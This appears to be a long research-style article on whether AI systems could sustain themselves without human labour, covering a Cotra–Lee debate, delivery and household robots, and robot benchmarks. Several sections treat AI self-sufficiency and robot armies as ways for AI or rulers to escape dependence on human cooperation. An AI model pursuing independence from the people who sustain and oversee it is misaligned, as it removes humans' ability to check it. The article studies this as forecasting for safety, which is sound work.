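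Lee instead expects people and robots to remain complements. A cheap specialised robot would do 95 to 99% of a job, and the firm would hire a person for the rest, perhaps to carry parts to the machine or unload a self-driving truck. That arrangement is profitable, so companies may have little reason to automate the remaining tasks. Those tasks are also scattered, and workers have to be on site to do them, whether that means climbing a telephone pole, crawling under a floor to connect a fibre, or working at a mine in Chile.

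This objection to Cotra's forecast is the hardest to answer. Even if only 1% of the work still needed people, AI systems would not be self-sufficient as long as that work was essential and no machine could do it. Her best reply is that general-purpose robots would make the remaining work cheap to automate, but this depends on advances in robotics that have not happened yet.

### The slow spread of delivery robots

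Lee's intuition that physical technology takes longer than expected comes partly from delivery robots, which don't manipulate objects. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia, where the company Starship ran wheeled robots that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't. Lee couldn't say exactly why, though he suspected a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin margins.

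Some delivery robots need people's help on the street. Full Stack Economics' *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results* reports that Starship's robots crossed the road unassisted, while a woman on a scooter had to ferry another company's robot across. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) reports that passers-by in several American cities have kicked and toppled delivery robots, and that one robot in Los Angeles could not get back up until someone righted it.

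Since Lee's visit, Starship has spread from George Mason to more than 60 campuses and is now moving its 1,200 robots to cities, according to King's *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (2026). In June, Starship Technologies (2026) said that its robots already make roughly one in five grocery deliveries in Finland, and predicted that its grocery business would grow tenfold within two years. Elsewhere the spread is still local. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) describes a rival's expansion into neighbourhoods with about 48,000 residents.

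The Finnish figure comes from the company, but if it is right, the example supports Lee less than it did. These robots spread slowly where they earned little and became common where conditions suited them. Lee's 2020 forecast also can't be judged yet, because he suggested in Ars Technica's *The pandemic is bringing us closer to our robot takeout future* that human delivery might seem outdated "in a decade or two". The case shows that a working robot can take many years to spread, but robots might spread faster through chip production, where far more money is at stake. However, the work there is also far harder than driving along a pavement.

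### Routes that bypass robots

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Very capable AI might develop a different technology, such as tiny self-replicating machines that borrow from biology, and she finds it hard to be confident that the chance of this is very low. Lee doesn't rule it out either, but he thinks a new approach of this kind could take decades. He notes that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency, and nobody knows how to manufacture a finger that heals.

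Neither has much evidence on this, because the question is how quickly minds more capable than any that exist could invent things. Tracking robots can therefore show that AI systems are getting closer to self-sufficiency by one route, but it can't show that they are far from it by every route.

### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra proposes asking how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AI systems, and how specialised those people must be. Both debaters would learn more from tracking this number as it gradually falls than from waiting for a milestone that arrives late. Cotra guesses that the number today is tens of millions. She suggested that a later AI population might need only about a thousand unskilled workers, wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI could direct them. Cotra and Lee agree that something like this would be possible well before full self-sufficiency.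 Lee thinks the gap would be a decade or longer, but that the arrangement would take tens of millions of people.

The number might stay high because of Lee's scattered tasks. A site that needs one person present around the clock needs at least four employees, since a week has 168 hours. If there were 250,000 such sites (an invented figure), they would employ about a million people, even if each site had only one job that robots couldn't do.

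The number of people AI systems need matters for safety because systems that need a million people depend on the cooperation of a whole society, while a small group could choose to sustain systems that need only a few thousand. Coefficient Giving asks in its note whether people could deliberately keep AI systems reliant on them. Counting the people those systems still need would show whether such a policy was working.

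To get the number, Cotra wants a detailed map of AI production that shows what people and machines each do at every step, from mines to chip factories to power plants. She suggests starting with how automated TSMC is now. Repeating the exercise later would show which tasks had moved to machines.

Even a crude map could show whether the number of people AI systems need is falling quickly or slowly. Suppose they need 30 million people today. Reaching 3,000 means halving that number a little over 13 times. If this took ten years, the number would halve every nine months and be about 2 million after three years. If it took 50 years, Lee's median, the number would still be about 17 million after three years. But the decline may not be steady. If general-purpose robots arrive late and take over many tasks at once, as Cotra expects, the number could stay flat for years and then collapse.

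The map would also be hard to draw. Chips and power plants depend on so much of the economy that whoever draws it has to decide where AI production ends. Counting the workers in a supply chain wouldn't show how many it could do without, because firms employ people for speed and quality as well as for tasks that would otherwise stop. Firms won't remove their staff to measure this, but records of how long a plant runs with no one on site would be a practical substitute.

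Asked what they would watch over the next two or three years, the two gave overlapping answers.

| | Self-sufficiency looks nearer if | Self-sufficiency looks further off if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | Robot hands improve steadily, humanoid production grows fast, and robots of any kind take over more of AI production | General-purpose robot models stagnate, or automation stops spreading through AI production |
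| Lee | Humanoids become more numerous, capable, cheap and repairable faster than he expects | Robotics advances rapidly but companies make very few humanoids |

Lee would count a rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them. He treats humanoids as the early warning sign because specialised robots usually leave a role for people. Cotra accepts that the last stretch may need humanoids or something more exotic, but expects specialised machines to do much of the earlier work. She would also want to know why robot hands are poor, and whether $100 million would be enough to build a great one.

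### Force without many people's cooperation

Military robots could matter long before AI production runs without people. Using force on a large scale has always required many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse orders. Robots could remove that need. Coefficient Giving gives the example of an autonomous army that could operate and maintain itself without people.

The same reasoning applies to human rulers. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) considered how authoritarian governments might use such weapons against their own populations to stay in power, rather than the usual topic of their use in war. Autonomous weapons might also stabilize decent governments facing violent rebellion. A commenter on the forum post *On AI Weapons* doubted that this benefit would offset the harm, because weak but decent governments could not afford enough of the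 weapons and face fewer violent revolts than tyrannies do.

The best objection is that an army without soldiers would still need mechanics. The National Interest's *Why 'Robot Wars' Might Not Be Our Future* describes a Lockheed Martin system that drives military trucks in convoy without people on board. When a bomb disables a truck, someone has to recover it and tow it to a maintenance bay, perhaps under attack. The article is old, but Lee's point about durability suggests that repair is still a serious constraint. An army that maintained itself would need many of the same abilities as self-sufficient AI.

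The objection works against the claim that an army could need nobody, but it is weaker against the claim that an army could need far fewer people, or different ones. A soldier who refuses to fire can stop an attack immediately, while a mechanic who refuses to work stops it only when the machines break down, which may be weeks later. Forecasters who want to track this risk would need to know how many people could halt a robotic force by refusing to cooperate, and how long the force could keep operating after they refused.

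## What can robots do on their own now?

Running a power plant or a chip factory without people would require automating thousands of smaller physical tasks. Robots already do some of these alone, manage others only in a laboratory, and can't do many of them. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February. They chose tasks that matter economically, draw on widely useful skills, and have been tried often enough for outsiders to judge.

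The assessment covers only autonomous robots, which leaves out most industrial ones. Each task gets one of five levels, based on the reliability, speed, cost and transfer of the machine that does it best, whatever its shape.

| Level | What robots have shown | Industrial tasks | Household tasks | Navigation tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | – |
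| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | – |
| Validated in lab | Most of the abilities needed, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | – |
| Pilot deployment | Real-world use in a limited area or role | – | – | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
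| Production deployment | Commercial use that pays and meets safety and quality standards | Picking and placing varied items | – | Moving underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached real-world use, but only one of the other 11 had. Part of this gap comes from how the tasks are defined. The furniture robot has to assemble a furniture model it never trained on, whereas an underwater robot qualifies by filming a pipe 50 metres down without touching anything. Still, the numbers behind the ratings show that much of the gap is real.

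### From warehouse picking to furniture

Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that moves items in and out of storage compartments, including books, bottles and bags of sweets that need a gentle grip. It works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, although an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots are over 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%. If a robot handled 200 items an hour, 99% reliability would mean two failures an hour, and 99.9% would mean one every five hours. One attendant could therefore look after about ten times as many robots at the higher figure, but we can't tell from interviews which figure is right.

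Sorting parcels is a little harder. The California company Figure filmed a humanoid robot doing it for an hour without cuts. The robot turned boxes to expose their barcodes and handled plastic packages more gently, spreading them so a scanner could read them. Figure claimed 95% accuracy. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and the video didn't show it coping with new types or sizes of parcel.

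Rivière and Denain don't regard speed as the main obstacle to deployment, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This is only partly convincing, because at the speeds they give as typical, three to ten times slower than a person, a robot does two to seven hours' worth of human work a day, which is less than one shift. A warehouse would need more than one robot to replace each worker, so speed affects the cost even if it doesn't decide what is possible. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot folds the washing.

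How well robots fold laundry depends heavily on the item. Napkins are all nearly the same flat square, while a pair of jeans can land in a heap in many different ways. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed for quality. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about 20 times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

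Robots are even less reliable when they have to insert small objects precisely. Physical Intelligence tested its robots on the "Robot Olympics", tasks that a roboticist had chosen to be beyond what robots could do at the time. One robot put a key into a lock and turned it, about five times slower than a person would. The company's robots succeeded around 52% of the time on average across the Olympic tasks they tried. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says in its headline that "they beat it in months". But a robot that succeeds only half the time is still far from useful, even though it has shown that the task is possible.

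The test's creator told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on cameras alone. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, which Physical Intelligence's robots lacked. This is some evidence against Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to gather the right training data. It isn't decisive, because the robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which led Rivière and Denain to suspect that it had trained on those same locks. By contrast, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips.

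Robots have done only parts of furniture assembly. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held planks in place for a simple IKEA shelf while a person drove in every screw. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip. No one has shown a robot choosing among screws and brackets, using the tools and following the plan from start to finish.

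Cable work is further along than its rating suggests. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors are on flexible cables that twist and sag, which robots usually handle badly. Rivière and Denain still rated cable connection low because their task takes place inside a cramped computer case, where no robot had tried it. CATL's result is also relevant to Binder's example of installing wire harnesses, which involves pushing in connectors but also the harder step of guiding a whole bundle of cables through a car body.

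### Why moving around matured before handling objects

A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course and still arrive, but if it is that far off when it reaches for a glass, it misses or knocks the glass over. A robot that only moves around also doesn't have to control how hard it presses or predict how an object will slip, bend or roll.

Navigation skills also carry over better from simulation, where robots can practise cheaply. Figure trained the lowest-level controller of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, then used it on real robots. For handling objects, the company has turned to recordings of people, which are much more expensive to collect. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that gathers them from the public because outside vendors couldn't supply enough data of the right variety and quality.

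Mistakes are often easier to recover from, too. A robot that stops halfway through frying an egg ruins it, but a delivery robot that doesn't know what to do can usually stop and wait. Some do get stuck in the middle of the road, though.

This tolerance for error lets robots navigate in places that people can hardly reach. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater robot, inspects pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, and mining companies run thousands of self-driving haul trucks. Rivière and Denain infer from several years of commercial use that underwater robots are well over 99% reliable. Commercial use is weaker evidence than a count of failures, because a customer might keep paying for a robot that often needs rescuing if human divers cost more.

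Robots are also limited in where they can go and for how long. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground. Most robots that work inside buildings stay within places their operators have mapped. The self-driving wheelchairs at Tokyo's Narita Airport, for example, may follow set routes while avoiding people. Operators have mostly avoided the problem of unfamiliar places rather than solved it. Unfamiliar objects are harder to avoid for a robot that has to handle whatever a household owns.

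### Why transfer is the main bottleneck

Most of the manipulation results above come from robots that developers had trained on the task, often with the same objects in the same room. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of its Olympic tasks, which is manageable for one task. But if a home needed 500 such tasks, collecting nine hours of data for each would take 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work, and some of it would need repeating when the owner bought new pans. DYNA could spread its training effort over 200,000 towels, but no household repeats one task that often.

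More demonstrations don't easily make up for added variety in a task. Google DeepMind trained a robot to lace shoes with 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of the task, and it succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version, it succeeded only 40% of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) makes the broader claim that generalization is a bigger challenge for robotics than agility or dexterity.

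Robots adapt to some kinds of change more easily than others. After training on data from around 104 homes, π0.5 tidied unfamiliar bedrooms almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, and its successor π0.6 could fold 50 new items of clothing in a new home. A robot that can clean plates in a new kitchen may still fail when the food has dried on or the dishwasher is nearly full. Nobody had tested such changes in an object's state when Rivière and Denain wrote.

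Pretraining on broad data is the most promising remedy they found. The Toyota Research Institute compared models trained for a single task with one that was trained broadly and then adapted, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task, but it still needed data from the task itself for the best results.

The transfer bottleneck matters most on construction sites, in homes and in repair work, where each job differs from the last. A factory can keep its parts, lighting and layout constant, so precision and long sequences of steps may hold robots back more there than unfamiliar surroundings do. Binder assigns half of the manual work in a self-reproducing economy to factories.

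### New results since February

In September Figure published a much larger test of transfer. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test whether humanoids running its new model, Helix 2.5, could tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels there. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, Figure had trained the robots on all three tasks elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them. A robot passed only if it finished the whole task, such as putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as failure.

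The robots passed 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56%, according to the news portal 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). They were still slow. The portal's *Figure新模型来了* (2026) reports that folding four towels took over five minutes.

A comparison model trained on the same task data, but not pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of human recordings, passed only 9% of the time. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so the recordings clearly helped. But the comparison model started from random weights, while Figure's previous model, like many robot models, started from an existing vision-language model. A comparison with a model of that kind would probably have shown a smaller gain. A more informative result is that Helix 2.5 matched its predecessor's success rate with half as much task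 data, even though Figure had trained the older model at the test site.

Index is also growing by about 50,000 hours of recordings a day, according to Figure. If more recordings keep improving transfer, the 56% result may soon be outdated.

Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). This widely quoted 2026 result looks far worse than Figure's, but both can be right, since Figure tested three tasks for which it had prepared its robots.

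Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April, made progress on new tasks and new machines. A two-armed industrial robot running the model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, even though the model had no folding data from that robot, according to The Decoder's *physical intelligence shows robot model with llm like generalization flaws included*. Ai and colleagues found that this matched teleoperators who were trying the task on that robot for the first time, after an average of 375 hours of practice on other tasks or machines. But the operators had to control heavy arms and imprecise grippers, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot compares with a person folding by hand.

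The same model completed only part of an unfamiliar air fryer task when given a single instruction, and it made several false starts. It did much better with step-by-step coaching. After several coaching sessions, the developers trained another part of the system to produce the steps itself, and the robot then needed no coach. A researcher quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* said that success in an early air fryer experiment rose from 5% to 95% after half an hour of rewriting the instructions. A robot's score can therefore depend partly on the person who writes its instructions, and a robot that fails a task may be able to do it with better wording.

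Companies are also putting broadly trained models into working machines. In October, Physical Intelligence began letting other firms adapt its models to their own robots. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows robots from more than a dozen partners, including a wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah. One small company, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly after four days of work with the service, which is fast for a factory task. But the partners repeated the same routine for each new job. They collected demonstrations, trained the model, tested it on the robot, and used the failures to decide what to collect next.

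Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported in late October that investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion for Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue yet. Amazon is further along with its own fleet. According to a December headline on HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, Amazon already runs a 62-billion-parameter robot model, about 12 times the size of π0.7, on 500 robots.

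### How much of the work people still do

DYNA's napkin run and Figure's 420 trials are good evidence of autonomy because the companies counted failures and reported whether anyone helped. Other results include human work that is easy to miss. In February, Physical Intelligence and Weave Robotics had a robot folding laundry at Sea Breeze Cleaners. It ran autonomously 92% of the time, according to Robohorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If a person controlled it for the other 8%, that is nearly five minutes of human work per hour. If the robot also worked at half human speed, each hour would replace only 30 minutes of human work, and the time spent controlling it would be about 16% of the labour saved. By the arithmetic of the industrial explosion, output could grow only about sixfold at that rate.

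A warehouse robot from Ultra, another Physical Intelligence partner, packed 165 items an hour using the company's model. Physical Intelligence also published a customer statement crediting its newer model with "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", which suggests that people still intervene remotely. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months and acknowledged that many unusual cases needed teleoperation. The wheel loader in the video had no operator inside, according to the caption, but someone may have been watching or helping from elsewhere.

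Home robots openly combine autonomy with remote control. Salvador reports that NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X, will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule a remote expert for harder chores. NEO has watered plants on video, but Rivière and Denain judged that this demonstration was probably not autonomous. A household may not mind who controls the robot, but the distinction matters to forecasters because a chore that needs a remote worker still takes human labor.

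Other demonstrations are hard to judge because the videos are sped up or show only part of a task. Physical Intelligence's bedroom videos run at up to ten times real speed. Skild AI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case is sped up by varying amounts, so viewers can't tell how long the task took. In a training warehouse, Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin, but it didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin, tie it or carry it outside.

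Even long factory trials can leave out the most important figure, which is how often a person had to step in. During ten months in 2025, a Figure humanoid at BMW's plant in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding. It ran for about 1,250 hours, or about 50 seconds per part. It worked behind extra barriers that BMW had installed. These numbers show that a humanoid can keep up useful work for months, but they don't include the number of human interventions.

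### Which ratings should change

Laundry folding should move up from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment". Rivière and Denain kept it at the lower level because no company had robots folding the full range of ordinary clothes commercially, but their definition of a pilot allows a limited role. DYNA's towel-folding robots arguably met that definition already. The robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners strengthens the case, since its customers presumably bring in items other than napkins. However, a robot that needs help 8% of the time isn't ready for the production level.

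There is a good case for moving food delivery from pilot to production. It was rated a pilot in February because delivery robots worked only in small zones. Starship has since reported that it makes a large share of Finland's grocery deliveries, and delivering groceries is much the same job for a robot as delivering restaurant meals. This change is less certain than the one for laundry, because making many deliveries doesn't prove that they are profitable.

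Tidying a bedroom should stay where it is, although the evidence for it is now much better. Figure's test included beds and toys in 30 real homes, so the evidence that robots can work in new homes no longer comes mainly from one company. But the robot failed 44% of its trials, and Figure ran the test itself in homes it had rented. The first independent records from NEO's paying customers would be more informative, if they separate the robot's work from the remote expert's.

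The right level for cooking is less clear. As of February, no robot had tried to learn new recipes from a few examples, and people had peeled and cut the ingredients before the most capable robot started. π0.7 has since peeled vegetables and learned to use an air fryer through coaching. Loading a sweet potato into one is still far from making pasta and a salad, so "early research" remains the right level until a robot completes at least one recipe.

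Announcements are not a good reason to move parcel sorting up. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put humanoids into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit is only entering an 18-month test of aircraft inspections for the US Air Force. Rising sales are also weak evidence. HumanoidMegaHub reports that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth in humanoid shipments, and entertaining visitors doesn't require the ability to sort parcels.

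Picking remains at the production level, but not every picking robot deployed in a warehouse stays in use. In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. An update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) reports that Amazon had stopped using the system by 25 February 2026, although the company said it would keep using the underlying technology.

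## How can a robot's ability be measured?

Anyone with access to a new language model can give it the questions other models have already answered and publish the scores within days. Robotics has no equally convenient test. Figure's 56% on household chores and DYNA's 99.4% on napkins came from different robots doing different jobs in different rooms, so the two numbers don't show which robot is better.

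*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports a large test of robot models run in September and October, explains why such results are hard to compare. Each result depends on the policy (the trained model that turns camera images into movements), but also on the robot, the starting positions of the objects and the surroundings. Two laboratories setting the same task may have different lamps, camera angles and cups. Trials are also slow, because someone has to lay out the objects, watch the attempt, put everything back and repair whatever breaks. Many studies therefore run only a few trials.

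Companies also choose what to film. A robot that succeeds once in ten tries has a 90% chance of producing at least one clean take in 22 attempts, and that take may look like one from a robot that almost never fails.

The start-up Robocurve wants to measure the abilities of robots as METR and Epoch AI have measured those of language models. It offers free testing software that works with 40 vision-language-action models. The company assumes that nobody has built a trusted measure yet, which seems right, although several partial measures have improved a lot this year.

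### Simulated homes

In a simulation, every team gets the same kitchen, and a computer resets it after each attempt. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) describes 1,000 everyday activities in a simulator that models solid objects, soft materials and fluids. Some of these activities are used in a yearly competition, and for this year's, BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) set 100 household tasks in seven scenes. It also released 20,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by teleoperating the simulated robot.

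The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and the robot may take up to 1.5 times the human demonstrators' average time. Software then checks a list of goal conditions, all of which must be met for full success. The Q-score gives partial credit, so a robot that meets three of five conditions scores 0.6.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) lists the first winner at 12.4% full success. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in 2026, with 41.2%. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) explains how the 2025 winners came ninth that year. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports a slightly higher score than the runner-up's, but on the public versions of the tasks.

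| System | Number of tasks | Versions of the tasks | Full success | Q-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 winner | 50 | Hidden from teams | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2026 runner-up | 100 | Hidden from teams | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026 ninth place | 100 | Public | 27.3% | 0.446 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong system | 100 | Public | 45.4% | 0.641 |

The runner-up's two scores together imply that its failed attempts still met about a third of their goal conditions on average.

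The rise from 12.4% to 41.2% is an imperfect measure of progress because half of this year's tasks are new. The results from Larchenko's team on the 50 tasks from 2025 are a better comparison. Its learned policy's Q-score on those tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even though the time limit was a quarter shorter. This probably understates the field's progress, since eight teams finished ahead of Larchenko's.

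Hidden versions matter because a team can tune its system to tasks it has seen. The BEHAVIOR Challenge also bars teams from repeating an attempt and submitting the best result. Without that rule, a system that succeeds 40% of the time could reach 78% by taking the best of three independent attempts.

Simulation is also cheap. Larchenko and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts in about 20 hours on eight machines for around $300, or 30 cents each.

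The low price comes with less realism, starting with time. The contest rules allow one second of computing for each simulation step, and 30 steps make up one simulated second. A system's computing can therefore take up to 30 times as long as the simulated events. The longest task lasts at most about 22 simulated minutes, but a team can spend nearly 11 hours computing it.

Larchenko and colleagues used this allowance when they gave 14 tasks to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It averaged a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their own policy on the same tasks. But the simulation paused while the model was computing, whereas a pan in a real kitchen would keep heating. A typical attempt ran about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), another test of the same model, lists times of 31 to 339 minutes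 for pouring liquid into a cup, a delay that a success rate doesn't measure.

Simulated sensors can also be unrealistically accurate. The positions that GPT-6 Astra read from the simulator's depth images were never off by more than about a thousandth of a millimetre, whereas ordinary depth cameras are often off by millimetres. The simulator's accuracy makes it much easier to line up a plug or a lid. The Shanghai system's underlying policy succeeded 94% of the time on a simulated test of two-armed handling, but 58% of the time on 12 real tabletop tasks. The tasks differed, so simulation doesn't explain the whole gap, but the simulated score would have been a poor forecast of the real one.

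Some readers have already mistaken a simulated result for a real one. Ticong reported an 88% failure rate on household tasks, which matches the 12.4% success rate of the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner. The 88% therefore probably describes the best simulated robot of 2025, rather than machines in people's homes. The equivalent figure for this year's runner-up is 59%, on twice as many tasks.

### Shared tests on real robots

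Organisers can compare policies on real machines by running them all on the same tasks and equipment. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a large testing service from the robotics company Dexmal and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The service uses a task set called Table30. *RoboDojo* (2026) has 18 real-world tasks on three types of robot, with ten trials per task.

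RoboDojo also has expert teleoperators, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice, attempt the tasks under the same constraints as the policies. This helps separate the limits of the software from those of the machine. If an expert can't do a task with those arms and grippers, a better policy might not help.

Fixed tasks cover only a narrow range of situations, though. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) instead let evaluators choose any task and setting they liked, at seven universities that owned the same model of robot arm. Evaluators ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were testing. They then gave each a progress score from 0 to 100 and said which they preferred. The group collected 612 such comparisons of seven policies.

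RoboColosseum does this on a larger scale. In six weeks, its operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They used a cheap arm, a research arm, a two-armed robot and a humanoid. Of the eight systems compared, five were vision-language-action models and three were general AI models, including GPT-6 Astra.

None of the eight succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories. The success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest (1 to 4 out of 10) and 0.4% on the hardest (9 or 10).

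In RoboColosseum's second test, developers first adapt each vision-language-action model with 100 demonstrations of the task, recorded on the same robot in the same place. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 then succeeded 84% of the time on the research arm and 94% on the two-armed robot, but no model completed any of the five tasks on the humanoid. Without adaptation, π0.5 scored at most 13% in any category, though on different tasks. A forecaster who sees a success rate above 90% should therefore first ask what the robot was trained on.

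The models' rankings also depended heavily on the robot. Kendall's W, which measures how well rankings agree on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was only 0.24 across the four robots. Results varied by task even on one robot. The model LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder, while another model, MolmoAct2, succeeded with the marker in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer. A test on one robot with a few tasks can't establish which model is best in general.

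### From pairwise comparisons to a ranking

RoboArena's evaluators all chose different tasks, so averaging their scores would reward policies that happened to get easy ones. Comparing two policies on the same task avoids much of this problem. The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets the chance that policy A beats policy B at

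P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

If the two abilities are equal, the chance of a win is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

Suppose A beats B in 75% of their comparisons, and B beats C in 75% of theirs. Each gap in ability is then ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap between A and C is about 2.2, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time. It can make this prediction even if nobody has compared A and C, which saves many trials. Leaderboards often convert the abilities to the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 1.1 is about 191 points.

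The basic formula assumes the same conditions for every comparison, which isn't true when the tasks vary. Atreya and colleagues therefore let the model estimate hidden groups of tasks with different difficulties. Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler correction, in which a policy with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty β with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

An evaluator learns little about which of two policies is better from a task that is too hard for both. Policies with abilities 1 and 0 succeed 73% and 50% of the time on a task of difficulty 0, but only 1.8% and 0.7% of the time on a task of difficulty 5, where almost every comparison ends with both failing.

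Atreya and colleagues checked their method by having evaluators score all seven policies on every task, which took 4,284 trials. Their pairwise ranking came closer to the ranking from these trials than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. A wide variety of tasks therefore seems worth the loss of experimental control when testing general-purpose policies.

But a ranking doesn't show whether any of the robots is useful. MolmoAct2, the strongest of the specialised robot models in RoboColosseum's untrained test, scored 58 to 77% in comparisons against an average rival, counting each tie as half a win. It completed only 6 to 13% of the tasks.

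Ratings also can't track progress over time by themselves. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating wouldn't change them. A robot rated 1,600 this year and one rated 1,600 next year could differ greatly in ability, unless the organisers keep some old policies in the test for comparison.

Evaluators could also cheat. Atreya and colleagues acknowledged that they had not investigated the effect of evaluators trying to distort the results. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the newsletter It Can Think, later reported that some teams had volunteered as RoboArena evaluators but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. A team could raise its ranking if it guessed which policy was its own and dropped the trials that went badly. RoboColosseum employs full-time operators, which should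 reduce this temptation but makes the test more expensive.

### Lists of challenges

Another approach is to list tasks that robots can't do yet and wait for a robot to do them. The roboticist Benjie Holson posted such a list, the "Humanoid Olympic Games", in September 2025, when he thought home robots were 15 years away. Its events include opening a door with a round doorknob and frying an egg. Physical Intelligence based its "Robot Olympics" on the list, and Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected* reports that the company completed 11 of the 15 events within three months.

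Such a list is good evidence about whether a robot can do a task at all, because its author fixed the tasks before anyone trained a robot for them. But a task counts as done after one success, so the 11 completed events are less informative than Physical Intelligence's average success rate of about 52%.

Companies can also prepare specially for a public list of tasks. In April, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled an orange 35% faster than Physical Intelligence and opened a lock 25% faster. Both companies knew these tasks in advance. New lists can help for a while. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes plans for further humanoid challenges, involving the US standards institute NIST, at a conference that opens on 6 December.

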